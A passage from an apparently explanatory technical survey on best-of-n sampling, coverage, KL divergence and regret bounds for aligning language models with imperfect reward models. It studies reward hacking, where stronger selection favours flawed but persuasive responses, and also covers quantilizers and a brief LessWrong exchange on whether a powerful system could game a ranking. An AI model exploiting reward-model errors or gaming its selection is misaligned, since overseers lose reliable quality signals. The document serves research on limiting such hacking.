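Sriraman and Block prove a counterpart for pairwise error. Let W⋆(q) be the win rate of q against a fresh draw from the base model when the true reward decides the winner, and let W(q) be its win rate when the scores decide. The two win rates can differ only on pairs where the reward model and the true reward disagree, and q makes each such pair w(y) times likelier than the base model does. The proof splits w(y) into a part up to M and an excess above M. The part up to M contributes at most M · ε_pw. The excess contributes at most E_M, because a single comparison can be wrong by at most 1. Together,

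| W⋆(q) − W(q) | ≤ M · ε_pw + E_M(q)

and this holds for every M ≥ 1, so an analyst can pick the value that gives the smallest bound. In the running example the comparator's true win rate is 0.95: it beats the ordinary and flawed answers and ties with the good one. According to the scores, it loses to the flawed answer, and its win rate is 0.94. The best choice of M is 10, where E_M is zero and the bound is 0.198. Here too the true difference, 0.01, is much smaller than the theory allows.

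### A limit on every algorithm

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound might seem pessimistic enough that a clever algorithm could do better. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case it cannot, except by a constant factor. Take any base model, any algorithm and any error level ε². Choose a coverage level C between 16 and the largest average coverage that any distribution has relative to that base model. Then some reward model and true reward with a squared error of at most ε², and some comparator with an average coverage of at most C, give

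Regret ≥ ¼ · √( C · ε² )

Neither more draws nor more computing time helps, because the proof sets every score to zero and then shifts the true reward against the algorithm's output distribution q. The reward for each response y changes in proportion to (π⋆(y) − q(y)) / π₀(y).

The size of the resulting regret follows from a short calculation. Let

D = Σ (π⋆(y) − q(y))² / π₀(y)

Multiplying the changes by ε/√D makes the squared error exactly ε² and the regret exactly ε · √D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is an equality for these changes. The remaining step is to choose a comparator that makes D large, and that choice depends on how far the algorithm moves from the base model.

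If the algorithm's average coverage exceeds C/8, the proof uses the base model as the comparator. D is then the algorithm's coverage minus 1, which is at least C/16 because C is at least 16. The algorithm does worse than the base model because it moves far from it without information that justifies doing so.

If the algorithm's coverage is C/8 or less, the proof uses a comparator that mixes the base model with the distribution that has the highest coverage, weighted so that the comparator's coverage lies between C/2 and C. D is then at least C/8. Here the algorithm incurs regret because it stays too close to the base model. In both cases, the regret is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²).

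To illustrate the cautious case with the running example's base model, suppose that every score is zero and the algorithm responds by returning a random draw. With C = 16 and ε² = 0.01, the proof's comparator returns the third response, which is the rarest, about 29 percent of the time. This was the flawed response and the worst of the three in the original example, but here the proof assigns it the highest true reward, about 0.995, and gives the other two about −0.01. The squared error is still 0.01, as in the original example. The regret is about 0.28, while the theorem guarantees a regret of only 0.1.

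The negative rewards show that the proof does not keep the true reward between 0 and the maximum that the framework assumes. The theorem also doesn't cover the original comparator, which has a coverage of 10, because it requires at least 16.

A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns worst cases. It shows that each algorithm has a bad instance, but not that any single instance is bad for all algorithms. On any particular instance, a rule that happened to return the best response every time would have no regret, but nobody could know in advance which rule that was. The theorem also doesn't predict the regret from using a typical reward model with a given squared error. A model that scores every response zero gives no information about which response is better, whereas the reward model in the running example has the same squared error and still ranks the good answer above the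 ordinary one.

### Where coverage comes from

These results take the base model's coverage as given. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how it arises from next-token prediction, the standard pretraining method, which adjusts a language model to make the texts in a dataset as probable as possible. They measure coverage with the tail measure Cov_M, averaged over prompts, and use the distribution π_D that generated the training data as the comparator.

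This is useful only if the data contain good responses, in which case a model that covers the data also covers the task. Suppose that π_D gives a correct response 10 percent of the time and that Cov_M between π_D and the trained model is 0.01 at M = 20. A comparator that gives only the correct responses is at most ten times as likely as π_D to give any of them. Its tail measure at M = 10 × 20 = 200 is then at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Chen and colleagues show that this tail measure determines how well best-of-n can do with access to a true reward of 0 or 1, with regret proportional to Cov_M when the number of draws is proportional to M.

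The usual measure of success in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss, which is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π_D and the model. This divergence is the mean of log w over the training distribution, while Cov_M is the probability that log w is at least log M. A small mean limits the tail:

Cov_M ≤ KL / (log M − 1) for M greater than e

However, this bound is often useless for long responses because the divergence adds up over tokens. If each token of a 1,000-token response contributes 0.01, the total is 10. By this formula, bringing Cov_M down to 0.1 would require an M of about e¹⁰⁰.

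Chen and colleagues' main theorem shows that coverage can be good even when the divergence is large. Let m be the number of training examples, and let K(α) be the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class being trained, with log-probabilities accurate to within α. For M of at least 8, the model that makes the training data most probable satisfies, up to a constant factor and with probability at least 1 − δ,

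Cov_M ≤ (1 / log M) · [ log K(α) / m + α ] + [ log K(c · log M) + log(1/δ) ] / m

for any α > 0, where c is a fixed constant. The length of the response does not appear explicitly, though it can affect K. For a simple class of models that predict each token from a small number of fixed features, length enters only through logarithms. In the same class, the Kullback–Leibler divergence can grow in direct proportion to length.

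The reason is the logarithm in the training objective. Whenever the model gives a training example less than 1/M of its probability under π_D, it loses at least log M in log-likelihood on that example relative to π_D. A model that did this on many examples would fit the data worse than π_D, so training would not select it. But the model can still miss a few rare responses. Suppose the training distribution gives a certain answer 1 percent of the time. A dataset of 50 examples has a 61 percent chance of not containing that answer, and a model that copies the observed frequencies would then give it a probability of zero. The divergence would be infinite even though the model fails to cover only 1 percent of the distribution.

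Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on a synthetic graph-reasoning task. They trained models and measured how often at least one of several samples was correct. During training, the divergence improved steadily, while coverage sometimes worsened. The two measures predicted success about equally well for small numbers of samples, but coverage predicted it better for large numbers. In a second experiment with three response lengths, the final divergence grew in proportion to length, but the final coverage did not.

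This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from a task where the researchers knew π_D. The theorem also assumes that some model in the class matches π_D exactly and that training finds the best fit to the data. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model a few examples at a time. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can then deteriorate in proportion to response length, even for their simple class of models, and that rescaling the updates removes the problem. They analyze pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but not how coverage changes when a developer then trains the model with RLHF.

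Coverage is also hard to measure outside such experiments, because computing the density ratio requires the probabilities under π_D, which are unknown for ordinary text. Distillation is an exception, because the developer trains one model on the outputs of another and can look up the teacher's probabilities. For other cases, Chen and colleagues propose choosing between saved versions of a model with a tournament based on quantities a developer can estimate. On the graph task, the tournament picked versions that succeeded more often over repeated samples than the version with the lowest divergence did.

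## How best-of-n changes the distribution of responses

The distribution πₙ that best-of-n produces has an exact formula, which uses only the base model's probabilities and the order of the scores, not the true reward. Its consequences therefore hold however good or bad the reward model is, and they don't show whether the chosen response is better.

### The exact law

For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the base model scores at or below y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly below y. Suppose for now that no two responses share a score. Best-of-n returns y or something lower exactly when all n draws score at or below y, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. It returns something strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The difference is the probability of y itself:

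πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this by dividing a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per response. Each segment is as long as the response's base probability, and the segments run from the lowest score on the left to the highest on the right. Drawing a response is the same as picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n picks n random points and keeps the one furthest to the right. In the running example, the ordinary answer occupies the line from 0 to 0.89, the good answer from 0.89 to 0.99, and the flawed answer from 0.99 to 1.

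| Response | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 19 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.890 | 0.558 | 0.109 | 0.000 |
| Good | 0.100 | 0.393 | 0.717 | 0.366 |
| Flawed but persuasive | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.174 | 0.634 |

The good answer gains at first and then loses to the flawed answer, which has the top score.

If several responses share a score and best-of-n breaks ties at random, F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ is the total probability of the tied responses. Best-of-n changes how often each score occurs, but responses with the same score keep the relative proportions they had under the base model.

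### Why no response becomes more than n times likelier

Without ties, F(y) − F⁻(y) is just π₀(y), so factoring the formula for πₙ(y) gives the density ratio:

w(y) = πₙ(y) / π₀(y) = F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ + F(y)ⁿ⁻² · F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)ⁿ⁻¹

The sum has n terms, each at most 1, so it is at most n, the limit used in the earlier bounds. It contains no likelihoods, so the estimator by Schweisthal and colleagues needs only score ranks.

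For a rare response, F(y) and F⁻(y) are almost equal, so the ratio is close to n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, a response at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely, while one in the middle becomes 2,048 times less likely. The ratio equals 1 when F(y) = n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.83 for n = 16 and 0.96 for n = 128. Best-of-16 therefore makes roughly the top 17 percent of responses more likely and the rest less likely.

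Since most responses have a ratio well below n, the average coverage of πₙ is also smaller than n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the χ²-divergence between πₙ and the base model is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Adding 1 gives a limit on average coverage:

C(πₙ) ≤ n² / (2n − 1)

For large n this is about n/2. Using it in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the reward model's mean error lowers the bound by a factor of about √2. In the running example with n = 19, the bound falls from 0.44 to 0.31. The actual mean error is 0.17, which is the probability of returning the flawed answer.

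### The win rate under the reward model's own ranking

Suppose best-of-n competes against one fresh draw from the base model, and the reward model picks the winner. The contest involves n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. If there are no ties, each is equally likely to have the highest score, and best-of-n wins whenever the highest is among its own n. Its win rate is therefore

n / (n + 1)

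or about 94 percent for n = 16.

Ties can only lower the win rate. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most n/(n + 1) in general, and that as n grows it approaches 1 minus half the base probability of the top-scoring response. In the running example with n = 19, the bound is 0.95 but the win rate is 0.895, mainly because the two responses being compared are often both the ordinary answer and therefore tie.

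A high win rate of this kind is not evidence that the reward model works. If a developer replaced the reward model with a program that gave each possible response a fixed random number, best-of-16 would still win 94 percent of contests by that program's ranking. But averaged over the possible assignments of numbers, its responses would be no better than single draws. The formula predicts a win rate of 98.5 percent for best-of-64, whereas WebGPT's human raters preferred the best-of-64 answers 68 percent of the time. Some of that gap would remain even with a better reward model, because human raters disagree with one another.

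### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Researchers usually measure how far a method has moved from the base model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the mean of log w(y) over the method's own responses. KL(πₙ ‖ π₀) denotes its value under best-of-n, in nats if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Developers often treat a small value as a sign that the model has kept its other abilities, and they compare alignment methods by plotting reward or win rate against divergence.

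The line of segments leads to a formula for best-of-n. The rightmost of n random points lies below u with probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n · uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single random point. The divergence between these two distributions of points is the mean of log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) over the position of the rightmost point:

log n + (n − 1) · (mean of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u has a mean of −1/n for the rightmost point.

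| n | Largest possible density ratio | Win rate by the scores, without ties | log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.992 | 3.86 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 0.999 | 5.91 |

The divergence grows slowly. For large n, doubling the number of draws adds only about 0.69 nats.

Mroueh uses this growth rate to limit how much the mean score can rise. Suppose the base model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (the technical term is sub-Gaussian). Then any distribution q, however a developer obtains it, satisfies

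mean score under q − mean score under π₀ ≤ σ · √( 2 · KL(q ‖ π₀) )

The 2025 journal version of the paper, by Mroueh and Nitsure, keeps this result. For best-of-n, going from 16 to 1000 draws, about 62 times as many, raises the limit by a factor of only 1.8. In the running example, the scores span a range of 0.7, so σ = 0.35 is a valid choice. With n = 19 the limit on the increase is 0.64, and the actual increase is 0.48, from 0.367 to 0.852.

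### The formula is only an upper bound

Many papers, including Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper, took log n − (n − 1)/n to be the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound. The formula gives the divergence between positions on the line, but a user sees only which segment a point falls in. Merging positions into segments discards information, which cannot increase KL divergence (the data processing inequality). Mroueh bases a more general proof on this inequality, using exponential random variables instead of points on a line. The formula is exact when the scores vary continuously, so that no single score has positive probability.

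In the running example with n = 19, the three responses contribute

0.109 · log(0.109/0.89) + 0.717 · log(0.717/0.10) + 0.174 · log(0.174/0.01) ≈ −0.23 + 1.41 + 0.50 = 1.68

while the formula gives 2.00. The gap widens as n grows. The divergence can't exceed log 100 ≈ 4.61, the value for a procedure that always returns the flawed answer, but the formula increases without limit.

Beirami and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which the base model has two equally likely responses with scores 0 and 1. The divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, since best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better response. With n = 10 it is 0.685, less than half the formula's 1.40. The same figures apply to a checker that passes half of the responses and fails the rest, even if the base model can produce billions of texts. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking doesn't change the proportions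 within the passing group or the failing group, so the divergence depends only on how much the probability of passing changes.

For open-ended prompts with finely graded scores, the error may be tiny. Beirami and colleagues show that, if no two responses share a score, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are the same response. If no response had a probability above 10⁻²³, the error with 1000 draws would be less than 10⁻¹⁶ nats.

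Short factual questions are different because the base model keeps giving the same answer. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, a language model from Google, on four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. They scored responses first by the base model's log-likelihood and then by a score that favoured short answers. On prompts such as one asking for the capital of France, the formula's value was already well above the divergence at an n of about 20. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, so the test doesn't show how common it is.

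They also propose an estimate that uses the base probability ε of the response that best-of-n returns:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · log( [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] / ε )

This estimate never exceeds the old formula. In the running example with n = 19, it averages 1.71, close to the true divergence of 1.68. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that its average is never below the true divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. The estimate requires likelihoods, so a developer who receives only text and scores must rely on the upper bound.

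Published curves that plot best-of-n's reward or win rate against the divergence given by the formula overstate how far it moves from the base model. This makes it look worse than it is in comparisons with other methods.

### The exponentially tilted distribution

RLHF typically tries to raise the mean score while penalising divergence from the base model. For a chosen penalty β > 0, it looks for the distribution q that maximises

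mean score under q − β · KL(q ‖ π₀)

The best q is the exponentially tilted distribution,

q_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute r(y) = β · log( Z · q_β(y)/π₀(y) ) into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q_β)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when q = q_β. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same family is also the solution when the developer limits the divergence instead of penalizing it. No other distribution with the same divergence has a higher mean score.

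Best-of-n can come very close to this family, though it is not generally a member. In the running example, the tilted distribution with β of about 0.1445 has a divergence of 1.68, the same as best-of-19.

| | Best-of-19 | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Good | 0.717 | 0.746 |
| Flawed but persuasive | 0.174 | 0.149 |
| Mean score | 0.852 | 0.852 |

The mean scores differ by less than 0.001, so the distributions must also be similar. Yang and colleagues prove that if a method diverges from the base model no more than q_β does, and its mean score is within η of the optimum, then its divergence from q_β is at most η/β. Here that divergence is about 0.003 nats.

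### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

Best-of-n comes closest to the optimum when the objective is win rate. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence from the base model π₀, assuming continuous scores. Under the reward model's ranking, a response y beats a fresh draw from the base model with probability F(y), so F(y) replaces the score in the KL-regularised problem. The solution is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(c · F(y)), where the constant c depends on the permitted divergence. Its advantage over best-of-n is largest at n = 2, where its win rate is 67.6 percent and that of best-of-2 is 66.7 percent. At n = 16 the difference is about 0.01 percentage points.

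The two distributions are similar because both weight responses almost exponentially near the top of the ranking. Best-of-n weights a response y by n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals n · exp((n − 1) · log F(y)). When F(y) is close to 1, log F(y) is close to F(y) − 1, so the weight is almost exponential in F(y).

This optimality concerns divergence, and other rules can need fewer draws. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a rule that keeps drawing until a response reaches a fixed score. When each response has a low probability, this rule can match the 94.1 percent win rate of best-of-16 by accepting only the top 11.8 percent of responses. It needs 8.5 draws on average instead of 16, but its divergence is 2.14 nats instead of 1.84.

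A small divergence also doesn't guarantee that responses look the same to a reader. Gui and colleagues found large changes in response length that their estimates of KL divergence didn't reflect. In their dialogue experiment with n = 8, best-of-n itself achieved a high win rate and changed length little.

The evidence is more mixed when the objective is mean score. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution as responses get longer, but only under the strong assumptions that tokens are independent draws from the same distribution and that the score is a sum of separate contributions from each token. The number of draws must also grow exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response requires e¹⁰, or about 22,000, draws. The theorem also shows only that the divergence per token goes to zero, which doesn't guarantee that the two distributions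 become similar. With a total divergence of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, they would be very different even though the divergence per token is only 0.01 nats.

Yang and colleagues got more encouraging results in numerical tests with randomly generated base models and scores. With more than 1,000 possible responses, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1000. With fewer than ten responses, it stayed below 0.5 nats. But random scores may not resemble those of a trained reward model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which proposes a way to sample approximately from tilted distributions, plots an example in which best-of-n stays clearly short of the optimum until n reaches about 50.

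Mroueh gives a bound for finite n that doesn't assume independent tokens. For scores between −M and M, it compares best-of-n with the tilted distribution whose divergence from the base model is log n:

KL(πₙ ‖ q_β) ≤ √(2π) · (M/β) · (exp(2M/β) − 1) / √n

The exponential can overwhelm everything else in the bound, including the improvement from √n, because β has to shrink as the permitted divergence grows. For best-of-19 in the running example, β is about 0.04 and the bound exceeds a trillion nats. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) likewise concludes that best-of-n need not approximate the tilted distribution when n is finite.

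Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, while the tilted distribution also uses the size of their scores, so a single extreme score can make the two differ widely. Suppose the reward model gave the flawed answer a score of 10 instead of 1. Best-of-19 would still return it 17 percent of the time, but the tilted distribution would return it 51 percent of the time, even with β raised to keep the divergence at 1.68.

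With the original scores, the tilted distribution has a mean true reward of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for best-of-19, because it returns the flawed answer less often. If that answer's true reward equaled its score, both means would be 0.85. The probabilities, divergences, mean scores and win rates under the reward model would be the same in both cases, so a developer couldn't use them to determine which case applies.

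## Selection rules that limit reward hacking

Best-of-n has one setting, n. A larger n makes the candidates more likely to include a good response, but it also makes the final choice depend more on the reward model's errors. In the running example, the mean true reward of best-of-n peaks at 0.678 with 19 draws, then approaches zero as n grows further.

Several newer rules use n, the number of responses drawn, only to search. A second setting fixes the strength of selection, meaning how far probability can shift towards high-scoring responses. Drawing more responses then brings the output closer to a fixed target distribution without strengthening the selection. The rules differ mainly in the target distribution they use.

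### Inference-Time Pessimism

The target of Inference-Time Pessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues proposed, balances a high mean score against average coverage. For a chosen β > 0, it is the distribution q that maximises

mean score under q − (β/2) · (C(q) − 1)

Here C(q) − 1 is the χ²-divergence of q from the base model. Penalising it discourages distributions on which the scores could be badly wrong, because the reward model's mean error can be as large as √(C(q) · ε²). Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, call this principle pessimism in the face of uncertainty. Several of the same researchers had already used the penalty to train language models.

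The solution is the distribution described earlier, with the weights

w(y) = max{0, (r(y) − λ) / β}

Giving a response slightly more probability adds r(y) to the mean score and β · w(y) to the penalty, per unit of probability. At the optimum, r(y) − β · w(y) must equal the same value, λ, for every response that q can return, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Responses that score below λ get no probability.

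The algorithm approximates this target in four steps:

1. Draw n responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights of these n responses average 1.
3. Compute the largest weight any response could have, B = (R − λ)/β, where R is the highest possible score.
4. Draw up to n new responses, accept each with probability w(y)/B, and return the first one accepted. If the algorithm rejects all n, it returns one further draw without checking it.

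Suppose that β is 0.05 in the running example and that the first 100 draws contain 89 ordinary answers, 10 good ones and one flawed one. If all three had positive weight, λ would be the mean score minus β, or 0.367 − 0.05 = 0.317. This is higher than the ordinary answer's score of 0.3, so the ordinary answer drops out. The other two then have to satisfy

0.10 × (0.9 − λ) + 0.01 × (1 − λ) = 0.05

which gives λ ≈ 0.455. The good answer has a weight of 8.9 and the flawed one a weight of 10.9. Multiplying by their base probabilities, the target returns the good answer 89.1 percent of the time and the flawed answer 10.9 percent of the time, for a mean true reward of 0.80.

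In the last step, the algorithm accepts every flawed answer, 82 percent of the good ones and no ordinary ones. It accepts about one draw in eleven overall, and the chance of rejecting 100 in a row is about 1 in 15,000. It still slightly favors flawed answers over good ones because the scores don't reflect the error, but drawing more responses doesn't increase this bias.

### The regret guarantee

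Huang and colleagues prove that, for any β > 0 and any comparator with average coverage C, the algorithm satisfies, up to a constant factor,

Regret ≤ √(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

The theorem requires ε² to be at most 1 and n to be at least a constant times (R/β) · log(R/(βε)). Once n is large enough, it no longer affects the bound.

A short argument for the exact target q shows where the terms come from. The regret is the sum of three gaps:

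- The comparator's true reward can exceed its mean score by at most √(C · ε²).
- The comparator's mean score can exceed q's by at most (β/2) · (C − C(q)), because q maximises the penalised objective.
- The mean score of q can exceed its true reward by at most √(C(q) · ε²), which is never more than (β/2) · C(q) + ε²/(2β).

Adding these cancels C(q) and gives a total of √(C · ε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β). The penalty is just large enough to offset the reward model's possible errors on the responses that q makes more likely.

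Setting β = ε/√C makes the total 2√(C · ε²). The lower bound for every algorithm is ¼√(C · ε²), so no rule can improve on this total by more than a factor of eight in the worst case. Best-of-n can't match it in general, since even with the ideal n its worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3).

The bound is loose in the running example. With β = 0.05, it limits regret to 0.67, but the actual regret is 0.10. The bound is mainly useful for showing how regret depends on coverage and reward error.

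Choosing the ideal β also requires knowing C and ε, which developers usually don't know. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the algorithm easier to tune than best-of-n, because a developer can make n as large as the budget allows and adjust only β.

The algorithm's guarantee is scaling-monotonic, meaning that it doesn't get worse as n grows, but the algorithm's actual performance can still fall. If the algorithm beats the bound at a small n, more draws may bring its performance closer to the bound, though not below it.

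### Why a KL penalty can need exponentially many draws

RLHF aims for the exponentially tilted distribution, which also has a strength setting, β, separate from n. A developer could sample from this distribution in the same way, by accepting each draw with probability exp((r(y) − R)/β), but Huang and colleagues give two reasons not to.

One is the number of draws. Rejection sampling needs B draws on average to accept one response, where B is again the largest weight the formula allows. For the χ² rule, λ can't be lower than −β, because the weights must average 1, so B is at most R/β + 1. For the tilted distribution,

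B = exp(R/β) / Z

where Z is the mean of exp(r(y)/β) under the base model. If nearly all responses score close to zero, Z is close to 1 and B is close to exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is almost 500 million draws, compared with at most 21 for the χ² rule.

This is the worst case, and Z can be much larger than 1. In the running example with β = 0.05, sampling from the tilted distribution takes only about 42 draws. But suppose every response to some prompt scored 0.3 on a scale that goes up to 1. The sampler would need about 1.2 million (e¹⁴) draws to accept one, even though all the responses are equally good. The χ² rule would need 15 draws. Using the highest observed score in place of R would solve this problem, but the sampler would then be wrong whenever a later draw scored higher.

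The other reason is that the tilted distribution can fail to achieve the regret bound of √(C · ε²) whatever β is, as several of the same researchers had shown in 2024. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so a large shift towards a rare response increases it only slightly. Suppose a rule moves 5 percent of its probability to a response that the base model gives once in a million draws. This adds about 0.5 nats of KL divergence but about 2,500 to average coverage, which is the quantity that limits how wrong the scores can be.

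### A random choice from the top of the ranking

Sriraman and Block penalise the excess-mass divergence instead. Their target maximises

mean score under q − R · E_M(q)

where E_M(q) is the part of q's probability that lies above M times the base model's. The solution is to choose at random, in the base model's own proportions, among the top 1/M of responses by score.

Exceeding the cap of M never helps, because the penalty is R for each unit of probability above the cap, and moving a unit of probability to a higher-scoring response can't raise the mean score by more than R. Under the cap, the best choice is to make the highest-scoring fraction 1/M of the base model's responses exactly M times as likely, which uses up all the probability. If the penalty is smaller than R, the solution can be more complicated.

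To apply the rule, a program draws n responses, keeps the n/M highest-scoring ones (rounding up), and returns one of these at random. It doesn't have to estimate λ, draw a second batch or know the highest possible score. If n is at most M, it keeps only one response, so the rule is identical to best-of-n.

With M = 10, the top tenth of responses in the running example consists of the flawed answer (1 percent of the base model's draws) and good answers (another 9 percent). The rule therefore returns a good answer 90 percent of the time. The table shows the mean true reward for different numbers of draws.

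| n | Best-of-n | Random choice from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| 100 | 0.329 | 0.763 |
| 1000 | 0.000 | 0.805 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.810 |

The guarantee concerns win rate. For any comparator, Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a constant factor,

Win-rate regret ≤ E_M(π⋆) + M · ε_pw + 1/n

In their bound for best-of-n, n replaces M, up to logarithmic factors, so the pairwise-error term grows with each extra draw. Here M is fixed, and more draws only reduce the last term.

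The proof replaces the comparator with the closest distribution that satisfies the cap, which lowers the win rate by at most E_M(π⋆). Under the reward model's ranking, no distribution that satisfies the cap has a higher win rate than a random choice from the top 1/M, whose win rate is 1 − 1/(2M). With n draws, the rule comes within 1/n of that win rate. The proof switches between the reward model's ranking and the true one twice, and each switch changes the win rate by at most M · ε_pw.

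Sriraman and Block also state that the total variation distance between the rule with n draws and its target is at most 1/n, but this bound is too low. With 100 draws, the bound is 1 percent, yet in the running example the rule still returns the ordinary answer about 8 percent of the time and the target never does. The proof of the guarantee calculates the win rate directly from the ranks, so it doesn't depend on this bound.

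### How the two rules compare

Sriraman and Block prove that the χ² rule can be much worse than their top-1/M rule when the goal is a high win rate. For any c > 1, there is a case with a small pairwise error in which the χ² rule with its best β has at least c times the regret of the top-1/M rule with its best M.

For example, suppose 99 percent of the base model's responses have true rewards spread evenly over a tiny range just above zero, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1 percent are the worst responses, but the reward model gives them a score of 1. The comparator chooses at random from the tenth of responses with the highest true rewards, so its win rate is 0.95.

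A random choice from the top tenth by score returns a bad response 10 percent of the time and otherwise one of the best, so its win rate is 0.86. The χ² rule does much worse at any β. If β is small enough for the rule to distinguish between the correctly scored responses, it puts almost all the probability on the bad responses. If β is larger, it treats the correctly scored responses nearly equally, and its win rate is at most about 0.5. Its regret is then about five times that of the top-tenth rule, and this ratio grows without limit as bad responses become rarer, provided the range of the other scores shrinks even faster.

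However, the true rewards in this case are nearly all the same, so the χ² rule loses very little mean true reward. For mean true reward, it is the top-1/M rule that has the weaker guarantee. The same three gaps as before give

Regret ≤ √(C · ε²) + R · C/M + √(M · ε²)

and with the best M this shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), like the regret of best-of-n. The rule may do better than this argument shows, but its published guarantee covers only win rate.

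### Quantilizers

Quantilizers also choose at random from the top of a ranking. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them a decade earlier in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer takes a distribution over actions, sorts the actions by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top few percent. The distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. Taylor was concerned with software agents whose utility function leaves out something their operators care about. An agent told to make money on the stock market, for example, might cause a crash.

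The two rules' definitions have the same form. If the actions are responses, the distribution is the base model and the utility is the score, then a quantilizer that uses the top 1/M is exactly Sriraman and Block's target. They derive that target differently, by penalising a divergence.

The match is useful because quantilizers have a guarantee that doesn't mention the reward model. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm a response does. If q's density ratio w(y) never exceeds M, then

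mean cost under q = Σ π₀(y) · w(y) · c(y) ≤ M · Σ π₀(y) · c(y)

so the average cost is at most M times the base model's. MIRI gives the same figures for quantilizers: choosing from the top 10 percent multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1 percent by at most 100. The developer doesn't need to know what the cost is or be able to measure it.

Quantilizers are also optimal among strategies with this property. A bound that holds for every possible cost must also hold for a cost that is 1 for a single response and 0 for all others, so no response can become more than M times as likely. Under that cap, choosing from the top 1/M gives the highest mean score.

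The argument also applies to Inference-Time Pessimism if B replaces M, and to best-of-n if n does. In the running example, the reward model's mean error on the base model's responses is 0.01. Choosing from the top tenth raises the mean error to 0.1, a tenfold increase, which is the most the bound allows.

The bound is only useful if the base distribution rarely produces harmful responses. If 5 percent of a base model's responses are harmful, choosing from the top tenth could make half of the chosen responses harmful. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an intuition for when such a bound is reasonable: a teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. In *Explained simply*, a LessWrong discussion of quantilizers, one participant suggests that the base distribution could be a language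 model that its developer believes is safe. Another asks whether a powerful system could fill the top of the ranking with many trivial variations of one dangerous action. The reply is that the candidates come from the base distribution, so the system that ranks them can't add any.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games, where the possible increase in risk multiplies with each round. Suppose some harm occurs only if three independent responses in a row are bad, and the base model gives a bad response once in a hundred draws. The harm has a probability of one in a million under the base model, but this can reach one in a thousand if each response comes from the top tenth.

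### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n (2025) draws n responses and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). It behaves like best-of-n when β is small and like a single random draw when β is large. With β fixed, the output distribution approaches the exponentially tilted distribution as n grows. The KL divergence between them falls in proportion to 1/n, according to a result that Wang and colleagues use in their analysis.

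The rule always returns a response, so it avoids the long runs of rejections described above. But reproducing a target with very large density ratios still requires a very large n.

In the running example, soft best-of-n reduces reward hacking less than the capped rules do. With unlimited draws, its mean true reward peaks at 0.71, when β is about 0.12. At that setting, the flawed answer gets 2.3 times the weight of the good one. Raising β would reduce this advantage but return ordinary answers more often.

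### Best-of-Tails

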